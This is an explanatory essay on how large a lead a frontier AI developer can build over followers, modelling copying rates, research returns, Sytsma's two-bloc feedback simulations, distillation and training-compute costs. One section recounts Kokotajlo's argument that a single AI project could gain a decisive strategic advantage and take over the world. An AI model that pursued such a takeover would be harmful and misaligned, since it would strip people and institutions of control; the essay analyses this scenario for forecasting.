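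Erdil and colleagues report that, for many fields, no measure of research input fits the record of progress significantly better than the assumption that research input has no effect (λ = 0). The data therefore often cannot show that research effort produced the progress, though hardly anyone doubts that it did.

Even a precise estimate of r would not determine the gap between two developers, because all these figures compare a field, or one company, with its own past. *GATE* uses a default r of 1.25, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues, for a single pool of software that everyone shares. In that setting, a high r speeds up everyone's progress and gives a leader no advantage. OpenAI's record is also ambiguous because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, the company also draws on academic research. To use r as the exponent in k^r, a forecaster must also assume that a developer's methods come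 from its own research.

### Compute, talent and equal returns

The derivation assumes that compute rather than talent limits research. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, which is some evidence for this assumption. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas. But developers also hired quickly while they were buying chips, so the trends alone are not enough to separate the effects of compute and talent.

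Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and researchers using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers can easily substitute for compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier models.

Whitfill and colleagues find that adding researchers as an input to their model makes little difference to their forecasts. With researchers included, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In this check, they give researchers the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had given to compute. Correcting the swapped weights would bring the figure closer to 50%.

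For two competitors, talent matters more. Suppose research input is compute to the power 2/3 times researchers to the power 1/3, and both developers employ the same number of equally good researchers. The leader, with three times as much compute, then has an effective-compute ratio of 5.4 instead of 7.2. To match the leader's methods, the follower would need nine times as many researchers as the leader, and it would still have only a third of the leader's training compute.

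Ho and Whitfill also raise the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs. The effect on a leader depends on whose models set that size. If each developer's experiments only have to match its own models, a leader that trains models with three times the compute also needs three times the compute per experiment. It can then run no more experiments than the follower, so its advantage in methods disappears and the ratio returns to 3. But in Jones's equation, a fixed number of experiments cannot keep efficiency growing exponentially, so something else, such as a growing staff, would have to explain past steady progress.

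The leader's advantage in research also depends on how much compute each developer uses to serve customers. If a leader with three times the follower's total compute uses half of it for customers, and the follower uses a quarter of its own, the leader has only twice as much left for research and training. The ratio of effective compute then tends to 2^1.8 ≈ 3.5, and the lag falls to six months.

Whitfill and colleagues make a related assumption, that experimental and training compute grow at the same rate. They show that a difference in growth rates would not affect their result if experimental compute were about r times training compute. But OpenAI's experimental compute in 2024 was an estimated nine times its training compute, so their result depends on equal growth.

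If r differs between the developers, the lead no longer settles at a finite size. Even if a leader with r = 0.8 and a follower with r = 0.7 had equal compute growing fourfold a year, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's would grow by about 15% a year. None of the estimates above compares r across rival developers.

A difference in θ, the productivity of research, has a large but limited effect. With β = 0.5, a developer that makes twice as much progress from the same experiments ends up with methods four times as efficient, because improvements build on each other until new ideas become too hard to find. A follower with a third of the leader's chips would match the leader's effective compute if its research were 2.7 times as productive.

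## When copying is partial: conditions for convergence and divergence

Real developers share some of their methods, or share them late, so a follower usually combines its own research with methods it learns from the leader. Knowledge that reaches a developer that did not fund the research is called a spillover. Adding spillovers to the research equation takes one more term.

### The spillover equation

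Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's. When the two are equally efficient, x is 0, and when the leader is twice as efficient, x is 0.69. Each year it changes by

change in x = leader's growth rate − follower's own growth rate − m × x

The leader's growth rate widens the gap. At threefold growth a year, it is ln 3, or 1.10.

The follower's own growth rate includes only the methods it finds through its own research. If Jones's equation holds for both developers, this rate equals the leader's growth rate times k^(−λ) × e^(βx). The factor k^(−λ) reflects the follower's smaller research compute, and e^(βx) reflects the easier ideas it has yet to find.

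The last term is the spillover, and m is the copying rate. With m = 1 per year, a follower whose leader had stopped improving would halve the gap every 8.3 months by copying alone.

In the limit of fully private research, m is zero, so the equation's last term disappears and the efficiency ratio settles at k^r, which is 2.4 in the worked example. In the limit of free sharing, m is extremely large and copying removes any gap as soon as it opens, so x stays at zero and only the compute ratio of 3 remains.

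For values in between, x settles where the three terms cancel. This original calculation uses the worked example, with k = 3, λ = 0.4, β = 0.5, m = 1 and threefold efficiency growth a year:

ln 3 × (1 − 3^(−0.4) × e^(0.5x)) = x

The solution is x = 0.283, so the leader's methods end up 1.33 times as efficient as the follower's. Multiplying this by the compute ratio gives an effective-compute ratio of 4.0, which corresponds to a lag of ln 4.0 ÷ ln 12 = 0.56 years, or 6.7 months.

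| Copying | Leader's efficiency ÷ follower's | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 1 | 3 | 5.3 months |
| m = 1 a year | 1.33 | 4.0 | 6.7 months |
| None | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.5 months |

A little copying reduces the effective-compute ratio considerably, and further copying has a smaller effect. Even m = 0.25 lowers the ratio from 7.2 to 5.4, while raising m from 1 to 2 only lowers it from 4.0 to 3.5.

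With m = 1, the follower gets about three quarters of its efficiency growth from its own research. If the leader halted, the follower would need about 7.2 months to catch up, slightly longer than its lag. The difference between catch-up time and lag is much larger in Gan's scenario, where the follower depends far more on copying.

Copying also limits the efficiency gap in two cases where private research does not. In the first, methods never become harder to find (β = 0). If the leader's efficiency then grew threefold a year, the efficiency ratio would settle at 1.48 with m = 1, instead of growing forever. In the second, the compute ratio k keeps rising. The follower's own research becomes negligible next to the leader's, but x cannot exceed the leader's growth rate divided by m, which is one year of the leader's progress when m = 1. The ratio of effective compute still grows without limit,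 because k does.

### A follower that only copies

Now suppose the follower does no research and adopts each of the leader's methods after a fixed delay, the copying lag. Its efficiency today is the leader's efficiency one copying lag ago, so

x = leader's growth rate × copying lag

The spillover equation gives the same result if the follower's own growth rate is zero, with 1/m as the average copying lag.

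The table applies this rule to a copying lag of six months. The last two columns add the compute of the worked example.

| Leader's yearly efficiency growth | Efficiency gap | Effective-compute ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 5.2 | 8.0 months |
| 30-fold | 5.5-fold | 16 | 7.0 months |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 95 | 6.6 months |

Faster progress makes the follower much weaker relative to the leader, even though its lag gets slightly shorter. To keep the efficiency gap at 1.7-fold, the follower would have to copy within two months at 30-fold growth and within 29 days at 1,000-fold growth. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research therefore needs a view on whether AI also speeds up copying.

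### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Many people associate this with one AI project suddenly leaping ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a project could also gain this advantage if progress accelerated gradually and across many projects. He put the chance that one project in such a world would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more.

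He judged that several times since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. His example is the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as those 30 years.

He expected that a project could build such a lead because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up nearly as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its first bomb. A project could also fund itself with investors' money for several years without selling anything that revealed its methods.

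In terms of the copying-lag rule, Kokotajlo assumed that the leader's growth rate rises while the copying lag stays roughly the same. The efficiency gap then grows, as he expected. But a six-month copying lag equals 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then. At ten times the speed, it equals five years.

He later withdrew the argument after realizing that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

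He compared the race to two identical cars that pull away from the same spot a few seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time between them stays the same. This represents the case where every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot. The wind represents research that everyone can use.

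The copying-lag rule can include the wind by counting only the leader's own secret discoveries:

x = share of progress from the leader's secrets × growth rate × copying lag

If algorithmic efficiency grows 30-fold a year and copying takes six months, a leader that makes 10% of the progress itself has a 1.2-fold efficiency gap and an 18-day lead in methods. The gap would be 5.5-fold if the leader made all the progress itself. With a 30% share, the gap is 1.7-fold and the lead is 55 days. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

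But time may not be the right measure. One reader asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If so, his correction weakens the original argument less than he thought. Still, a leader that relies mostly on public research would have only a small lead in ideas.

Kokotajlo had started from a picture of gradual takeoff put forward by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano objected that a project that kept its innovations secret and refused to sell would fall behind those that sold. Trading, he argued, gives developers access to each other's private innovations, and the revenue lets them buy more compute and do more research. He also thought that compute, energy and data drive most progress, so a project with more compute than all others combined would already have to be a sizeable part of the world economy. But he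 accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily.

The objection about trade is weaker if a company can sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that Google sells access to its search technology this way. A developer that does the same keeps its copying lag long while earning money to expand its compute.

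Other readers questioned how much a lead in methods is worth by itself. One argued that if the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, it would have run out of fuel, because the economies around it could not have supplied its tanks. Another noted that in the age of battleships, any country with enough shipyards could quickly switch to a new design, so shipyards mattered more than designs. Compute is the equivalent of shipyards for AI developers. But stolen methods also take time to learn, and a third reader doubted that a slower team could learn to use the leader's code as skilfully as the leader within a few months.

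### Feedback between technology, deployment and hardware

In the spillover equation, being ahead gives the leader no further advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, includes several such advantages in a model of two competing economic blocs. A bloc with better AI uses more of it, learns from using it, earns more and buys more hardware. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when these effects make it grow by itself, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance within a relevant period.

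The model follows three gaps, each the logarithm of a ratio between leader and follower. T is the gap in technology, meaning how productive a bloc's technology makes its workers and AI systems, which is broader than algorithmic efficiency. D is the gap in deployment, or how widely each economy uses AI, and H is the gap in hardware. Each year they change as follows:

change in T = e_T + s_T × T + q × min(D, H)

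change in D = e_D + p × T + s_D × D − u × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = e_H + s_H × H + v × Y

(The letters s, q, p, u and v replace Sytsma's λ, β, ρ, τ and μ, some of which already have other meanings in Jones's equation.)

The e terms are temporary head starts. The s terms describe how each gap affects its own growth, so a negative s_T means technology diffuses to the follower, as −m does in the spillover equation. A bloc learns from the AI it runs (q), and better technology makes it use more AI (p). If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, the shortage of hardware slows its growth (u). Y is the income gap, and v is the part of it that becomes additional hardware each year.

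If hardware is plentiful, only T and D matter for whether the gaps close. Once the head starts are over, both gaps shrink to zero if

s_T + s_D < 0 and s_T × s_D − p × q > 0

These are the trace and determinant conditions for a system of two linear equations. The trace condition requires the gaps' effects on their own growth to be negative on balance. The determinant condition requires these effects to also outweigh the feedback between technology and deployment.

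A lead can therefore grow even though technology diffuses. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, s_T and s_D are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself, and p and q are both 0.9. A constant technology gap T would sustain a deployment gap of 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times T. The leader's experience from this additional deployment would widen the technology gap by 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 times T a year, while diffusion would close only 0.2 times T. In general, the feedback outweighs diffusion if p × q exceeds s_T × s_D.

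If hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI than its chips allow, which slows this feedback. But the leader can spend its higher income on chips. When capital adjusts quickly and technology diffuses, the gaps then still grow if

q × v > s_T × (s_H + v)

In the flywheel scenario, s_H is −0.2 and v is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gaps still grow, though much more slowly. They would eventually double about once a year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. Since T, D and H are logarithms, each doubling of a gap squares the underlying ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

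### What the simulations found

Hardly anyone knows realistic values for these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| s_T: effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| s_D: the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| s_H: the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| q: learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
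| p: effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| u: strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| v: investment of additional income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Depending on these two settings, 20–24% of the simulations were on course for convergence, while in 39–62% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 16–38%, the gaps were growing but had not reached that threshold. In this last group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years, which means many of the runs that count as divergent would look like a modest lead.

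A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of simulations that converged. With fast capital, 46% of simulations with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of those with a 24-month head start. The head start determines how large the gap is when the feedbacks begin to dominate, but whether it eventually closes depends on the feedbacks.

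In 96% of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, s_T was positive, meaning that better technology directly helped the leader improve its technology further. Sytsma treats these cases as intelligence explosions. In another 80 simulations, the leader pulled ahead by investing its income in hardware, and it pulled ahead through the feedback loop between deployment and learning alone in only two. An accompanying essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years for intelligence explosions, though some took only three, and 14.5 years for the other cases.

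The overall share of extreme outcomes is weak evidence of how likely they are, because it depends heavily on the range for s_T. Five eighths of that range is positive, and any positive value makes the gaps grow, regardless of the other parameters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should therefore have had a positive s_T, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Among the 1,500 or so in which technology diffused, only 82, or about 5%, reached a gap that large, and more than half converged.

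The upper end of the range is also questionable. Sytsma derives it from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. He assumes a fourfold speed-up, of which half matters for technology in general and a quarter of that remains as a lasting advantage for the leader, so the leader gains about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale each year. But s_T multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year only when T is exactly 1. It adds more when the gap is larger, which makes the lead explode.

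At the lower end, the fastest diffusion he considers is 0.30 a year, based on how quickly research results lose their value in other industries. Lowering the copying rate m in the worked example from 1 to 0.3 would raise its effective-compute ratio from 4.0 to 5.2. If AI methods spread faster than knowledge in other industries, the simulations understate convergence.

Sytsma gives two explanations for the near absence of pure flywheels. The more convincing one is that the leader runs out of hardware as it deploys more AI, and from then on its lead depends on how fast it can buy more. He also attributes the near absence partly to the narrow conditions pure flywheels require, but with his ranges, about 86% of the cases in which technology diffuses would satisfy p × q > s_T × s_D if hardware were plentiful.

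The model also leaves out alliances, third countries and most trade, and it assumes that AI can completely replace human labour. Sytsma presents the results as a study of which feedbacks matter, not as forecasts.

### Early and late interventions

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI. He applied each policy at three strengths to the simulations that had led to a hundredfold gap, and counted how many no longer reached that gap by year 20.

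| Policy | Avoided when s_T is positive | Avoided when technology diffuses |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well when technology diffuses because it weakens several links in the feedback loop at once. However, the figures in the right-hand column come from only about 80 simulations.

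The policies may do poorly when s_T is positive largely because they are too small. Strong denial lowers s_T by 0.06, so it makes s_T negative only if s_T started below 0.06. Values below 0.06 make up 12% of the positive range, and strong denial avoided the hundredfold gap in 12% of cases. The match is partly a coincidence, since a policy also counts as successful if it delays the gap past year 20. A follower able to slow the leader's research by more than strong denial does would presumably do better.

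Acting earlier helps the follower. With a positive s_T, strong denial succeeds in about 25% of cases if the follower starts while the income gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than the strength of denial, and that a follower who waits for proof of a decisive advantage can act too late.

When technology diffuses, the results show less clearly that the timing of denial matters. Strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and delay makes only weaker denial much less effective. At the fivefold gap, tripling the strength of denial raises its success rate from 30% to 93%. A follower that has missed the best moment could therefore still achieve a lot if technology diffuses.

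### Copying that depends on the size of the gap

Both the spillover equation and Sytsma's model assume that the follower closes a fixed percentage of the gap each year. Sytsma notes in a footnote that this assumption affects his results. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would grow, and those that grow without limit under the fixed percentage would settle at a very large but finite size.

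A finite gap can still be enormous. Suppose the technology gap, T, grows by 0.3 × T a year through self-reinforcement, while stronger copying reduces it by c × T² a year. The gap then settles at T = 0.3 ÷ c. With c = 0.1, the leader's technology ends up 20 times as good as the follower's, and with c = 0.05, about 400 times. Stronger copying also doesn't always stop the divergence. If the copying rate rises with the gap but levels off at 0.2 a year, the gap keeps growing because self-reinforcement adds to it at a rate of 0.3.

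Copying could plausibly change in either direction. Sytsma suggests that a large gap makes imitation more rewarding and that the newest methods may be the hardest to copy. But a follower has only so many engineers and chips to test and adopt what it learns, which may limit how much it can absorb in a year.

This original calculation compares three forms of the spillover term, all with m = 1. The second column is for the worked example, in which the follower also does research, and the last two are for a follower that only copies.

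| Spillover per year | Effective-compute ratio in the worked example | Efficiency gap of a pure copier, leader growing 3-fold a year | The same, leader growing 1,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the gap: x | 4.0 | 3-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Stronger for large gaps: x² | 4.7 | 2.9-fold | 14-fold |
| Limited: x ÷ (1 + x) | 4.2 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At today's speed, the form of the copying term makes little difference to a follower that does its own research. For a pure copier facing very fast progress, it determines whether the gap levels off at 14-fold or keeps growing. If the copying rate is capped, the copier can improve at most about 2.7-fold a year, however far behind it is, so any leader that improves faster than that pulls away.

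Even then, a follower's own research limits how far it falls behind. Under the conditions of the worked example, the leader's efficiency can't settle at more than 2.4 times the follower's, which is the ratio they would reach without any copying.

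## Why copying an advance can cost less than discovering it

The spillover equation takes the copying rate m as given. In practice, m depends on how much cheaper it is to copy a method than to discover it. Economists have studied this cost difference for farms, factories and countries since the 1960s.

### The economics of imitation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled how quickly people put known techniques into practice. Their evidence came from American farming, where educated farmers adopted new methods earlier because they could judge which ones were promising. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until others had succeeded. In the model, T is the level of technology that everyone could use in principle, A is the level in actual use, and A follows T at a speed proportional to the distance between them:

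yearly change in A = φ × (T − A)

The factor φ (phi) rises with education. If T stops improving, A eventually catches up completely. If T keeps growing at a rate g, a gap remains:

(T − A) ÷ A = g ÷ φ

In Nelson and Phelps's version, with φ = 1 and a frontier that improves threefold a year, g is ln 3 = 1.10, so the frontier ends up 2.1 times as efficient as the techniques in use. If the frontier improves 1,000-fold a year, it ends up 7.9 times as efficient. For a pure copier, the spillover equation, which measures the gap in logarithms, gives ratios of 3 and 1,000. Nelson and Phelps's version leaves followers much closer to the frontier when progress is fast, because the speed of copying rises with the gap itself rather than its logarithm.

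Nothing in their model is secret. The gap exists only because people need time to understand and adopt what they could already use.

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) presents a model in which followers grow faster than leaders because copying is cheaper than invention over some range. As a follower catches up, copying becomes more expensive and the follower's growth slows. Suppose a leader has ten methods that are equally useful and cost the same to discover. A follower can copy the easiest for 10% of the cost of discovering it, the next for 20%, and so on up to 100% for the hardest. Copying the five easiest methods then costs 30% of what it would cost to discover them. Copying all ten costs 55%, and copying the last one saves nothing.

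A follower may also need to do its own research to copy anything. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms invest in research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. If they are right, m falls when a follower cuts its own research, although the spillover equation treats the two as independent. A developer that did no research would then copy slowly, even if nobody kept secrets.

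### What imitation cost in four industries

In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first study to measure imitation costs, which Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, choosing firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating the other 14 would require.

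On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had specialised experience that no patent disclosed.

Patents raised the cost of imitation surprisingly little. Firms estimated a median increase of 11%, with about 30% for drugs but only 7% for electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

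These ratios are only a rough guide to AI. They include the costs of building factories and starting marketing, which an imitator also has to pay, so the saving on research alone was probably larger. The study also covered only legal imitation.

### How methods pass between AI developers

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate for the shortfall. It concludes that copying mainly helps the developer catch up, and that only its own innovations could take it past the frontier. To help it catch up, copying has to benefit the follower more than the leader, because methods that both adopt leave the compute gap unchanged.

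Once a method is published, a follower needs to do little more than read the paper and implement it, but the paper may not show how well the method works in a large model. For example, multi-query attention reduces the memory a language model needs, but when it appeared in 2019, its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. Its value became clear only as models grew (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The leader can read such a paper too, but a follower that recognised its potential first could get ahead for a while.

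With open weights, a follower pays only to run or adapt a finished model. This brings the follower to that model's level, but any further improvement requires more training.

Researchers who change employers bring know-how that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. A follower has to pay salaries to get this know-how, and richer developers can usually outbid it. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Researchers move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities to the largest companies. A recruit with an unfinished idea could in principle help a new employer overtake the old one.

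Sometimes a follower only learns that something is possible. It still has to do the research, but it can concentrate on one direction. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic took only about two weeks to produce one. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real delay longer than the release dates suggest.

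Public hints can narrow the search further. In 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, but at first disclosed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used an estimated half of the training compute. DeepMind published its full method the same day the academics published theirs. The academics therefore had a head start over anyone who had waited for DeepMind's paper, but they did not overtake DeepMind.

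Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example. In that time, the leader's effective compute would grow 1.9-fold at the worked example's rate of 12-fold a year.

Theft can transfer weights or methods. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the theft of methods was the more urgent worry, because developers were already working on the breakthroughs that later systems would need. He expected American developers' secrets to become equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. This forecast assumes that the Americans would otherwise be years ahead. At his baseline of roughly 3.2-fold efficiency growth a year, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to 10 times as much compute, and a four-year lead to 100 times.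 A six-month lead is equivalent to only 1.8 times as much. Theft alone can at most let the thief catch up, but Aschenbrenner feared that China could then overtake the United States by building more computing capacity.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original, stricter sense, the weaker model learns from the probabilities the stronger one assigns to every possible next piece of text. A competitor who buys access usually sees only the finished text, but training on that text can still work.

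DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows how the results depend on the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each token. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

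| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. A follower that wants only one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one that wants to match a leader on every skill.

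The evidence on how much distillation saves for broad capabilities is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many training tokens. Since distillation was only one part of its training, Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's savings. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. It also cautions that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere.

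Distillation is also a poor way to overtake the leader. A model usually needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well on many kinds of task, and the follower has to build the environments and pay for that training.

In early 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, the total would be 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, MiniMax would have paid $1.3 million, less than 1% of its yearly spending on research and development compute.

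Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the independent evidence is much weaker. The testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because the model could have picked up the name from AI-generated text on the web. Other analysts compare which words and phrases different models overuse. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much to conclude from them. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

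### What a copier saves in compute

If most research compute goes into finding out what works, a follower that already knows what works could save most of that compute. By one estimate, final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which gives a rough idea of how large the saving could be.

Epoch AI started with press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. It doubled the second figure because OpenAI's accounts spread this cost over several years, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million,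 most of the total for all the final runs. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of research and development compute spending.

Denain and Wu made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share of final runs | Cost of final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
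|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |

A follower that repeated only OpenAI's final runs would have spent about $480 million on compute and saved $4.5 billion. If its imitation had instead cost 65% of the original, the average in Mansfield's sample, it would have spent $3.25 billion.

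The true saving is probably somewhere in between. The follower still has to test methods on its own chips and data, and some of its runs will fail. OpenAI's other 90% also includes generating synthetic training data, which a follower must either repeat or replace, for example through distillation. Some of it paid for basic research that the released models may not have used. Staff and serving customers are additional costs.

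Copying also saves a smaller share of operations than of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs do, final runs would account for about 18% of OpenAI's operations, and repeating only those runs would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 5.7 instead of 10.4.

A copier can use the compute it saves to train larger models. Suppose the leader in the worked example has 3 units of compute and the follower has 1, and each uses 10% on final runs. The leader trains with 0.3 units and the follower with 0.1. If the follower can copy all the leader's methods, it can raise its share to 30% and match the leader's training run, with 70% of its compute left for other research. Its total compute is still a third of the leader's, and the leader could respond by raising its own share, leaving less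 compute for future discoveries. If the leader had ten times the follower's compute, the follower would have to use all of its own on final runs to match the leader's.

The Chinese figures provide only weak evidence that followers do this. MiniMax's higher share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% confidence interval 6.4% to 23.5%). That figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since the company disclosed only the compute it bought from outside providers. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion, and Cunningham and colleagues say the division of research budgets is one of the things they would most like developers to disclose.

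Both Chinese companies still spent more than three quarters of their research and development compute on something other than final training runs. This is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's view that copying takes research, but also with the companies pursuing their own ideas.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example of a follower using less compute is DeepSeek's training of DeepSeek-V3, which it did while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Josephson compares the model's final training run, which took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, with that of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. DeepSeek used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours, even though the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 and slower memory and connections.

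At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's final run cost about $4 million to $8 million, excluding earlier experiments, failed runs and salaries. If final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as at the other three companies, the total would be between 12 million and 29 million chip-hours. The upper figure is close to what Meta used for its final run alone. Meta's figure also omits experiments, so the two final runs can be compared fairly, but neither figure covers all the work of developing a model from scratch.

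Much of the difference between the two runs may come from a method DeepSeek did not invent. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, while Llama uses all 405 billion. The number of active parameters largely determines the computation per token, and Llama has about 11 times as many, which matches the ratio of chip-hours. If both models trained on similar amounts of text, this design choice could account for almost the whole gap in chip-hours. In 2024, Situational Awareness already listed mixtures of experts among the published methods.

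DeepSeek's own contributions include multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a method for training by trial and error. V3 also used mixed-precision training, an established technique that saves time by doing part of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. V3 combined copied methods with original ones, and the chip-hours do not show how much each method saved.

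A shortage of compute may also have encouraged DeepSeek to take risks. Epoch AI suggests that developers with less compute have more reason to gamble on unproven methods, while leaders tend to stick to familiar ones because a failed run costs them many times more. But it doubts that this outweighs the leaders' advantages, which include running more experiments and paying staff more.

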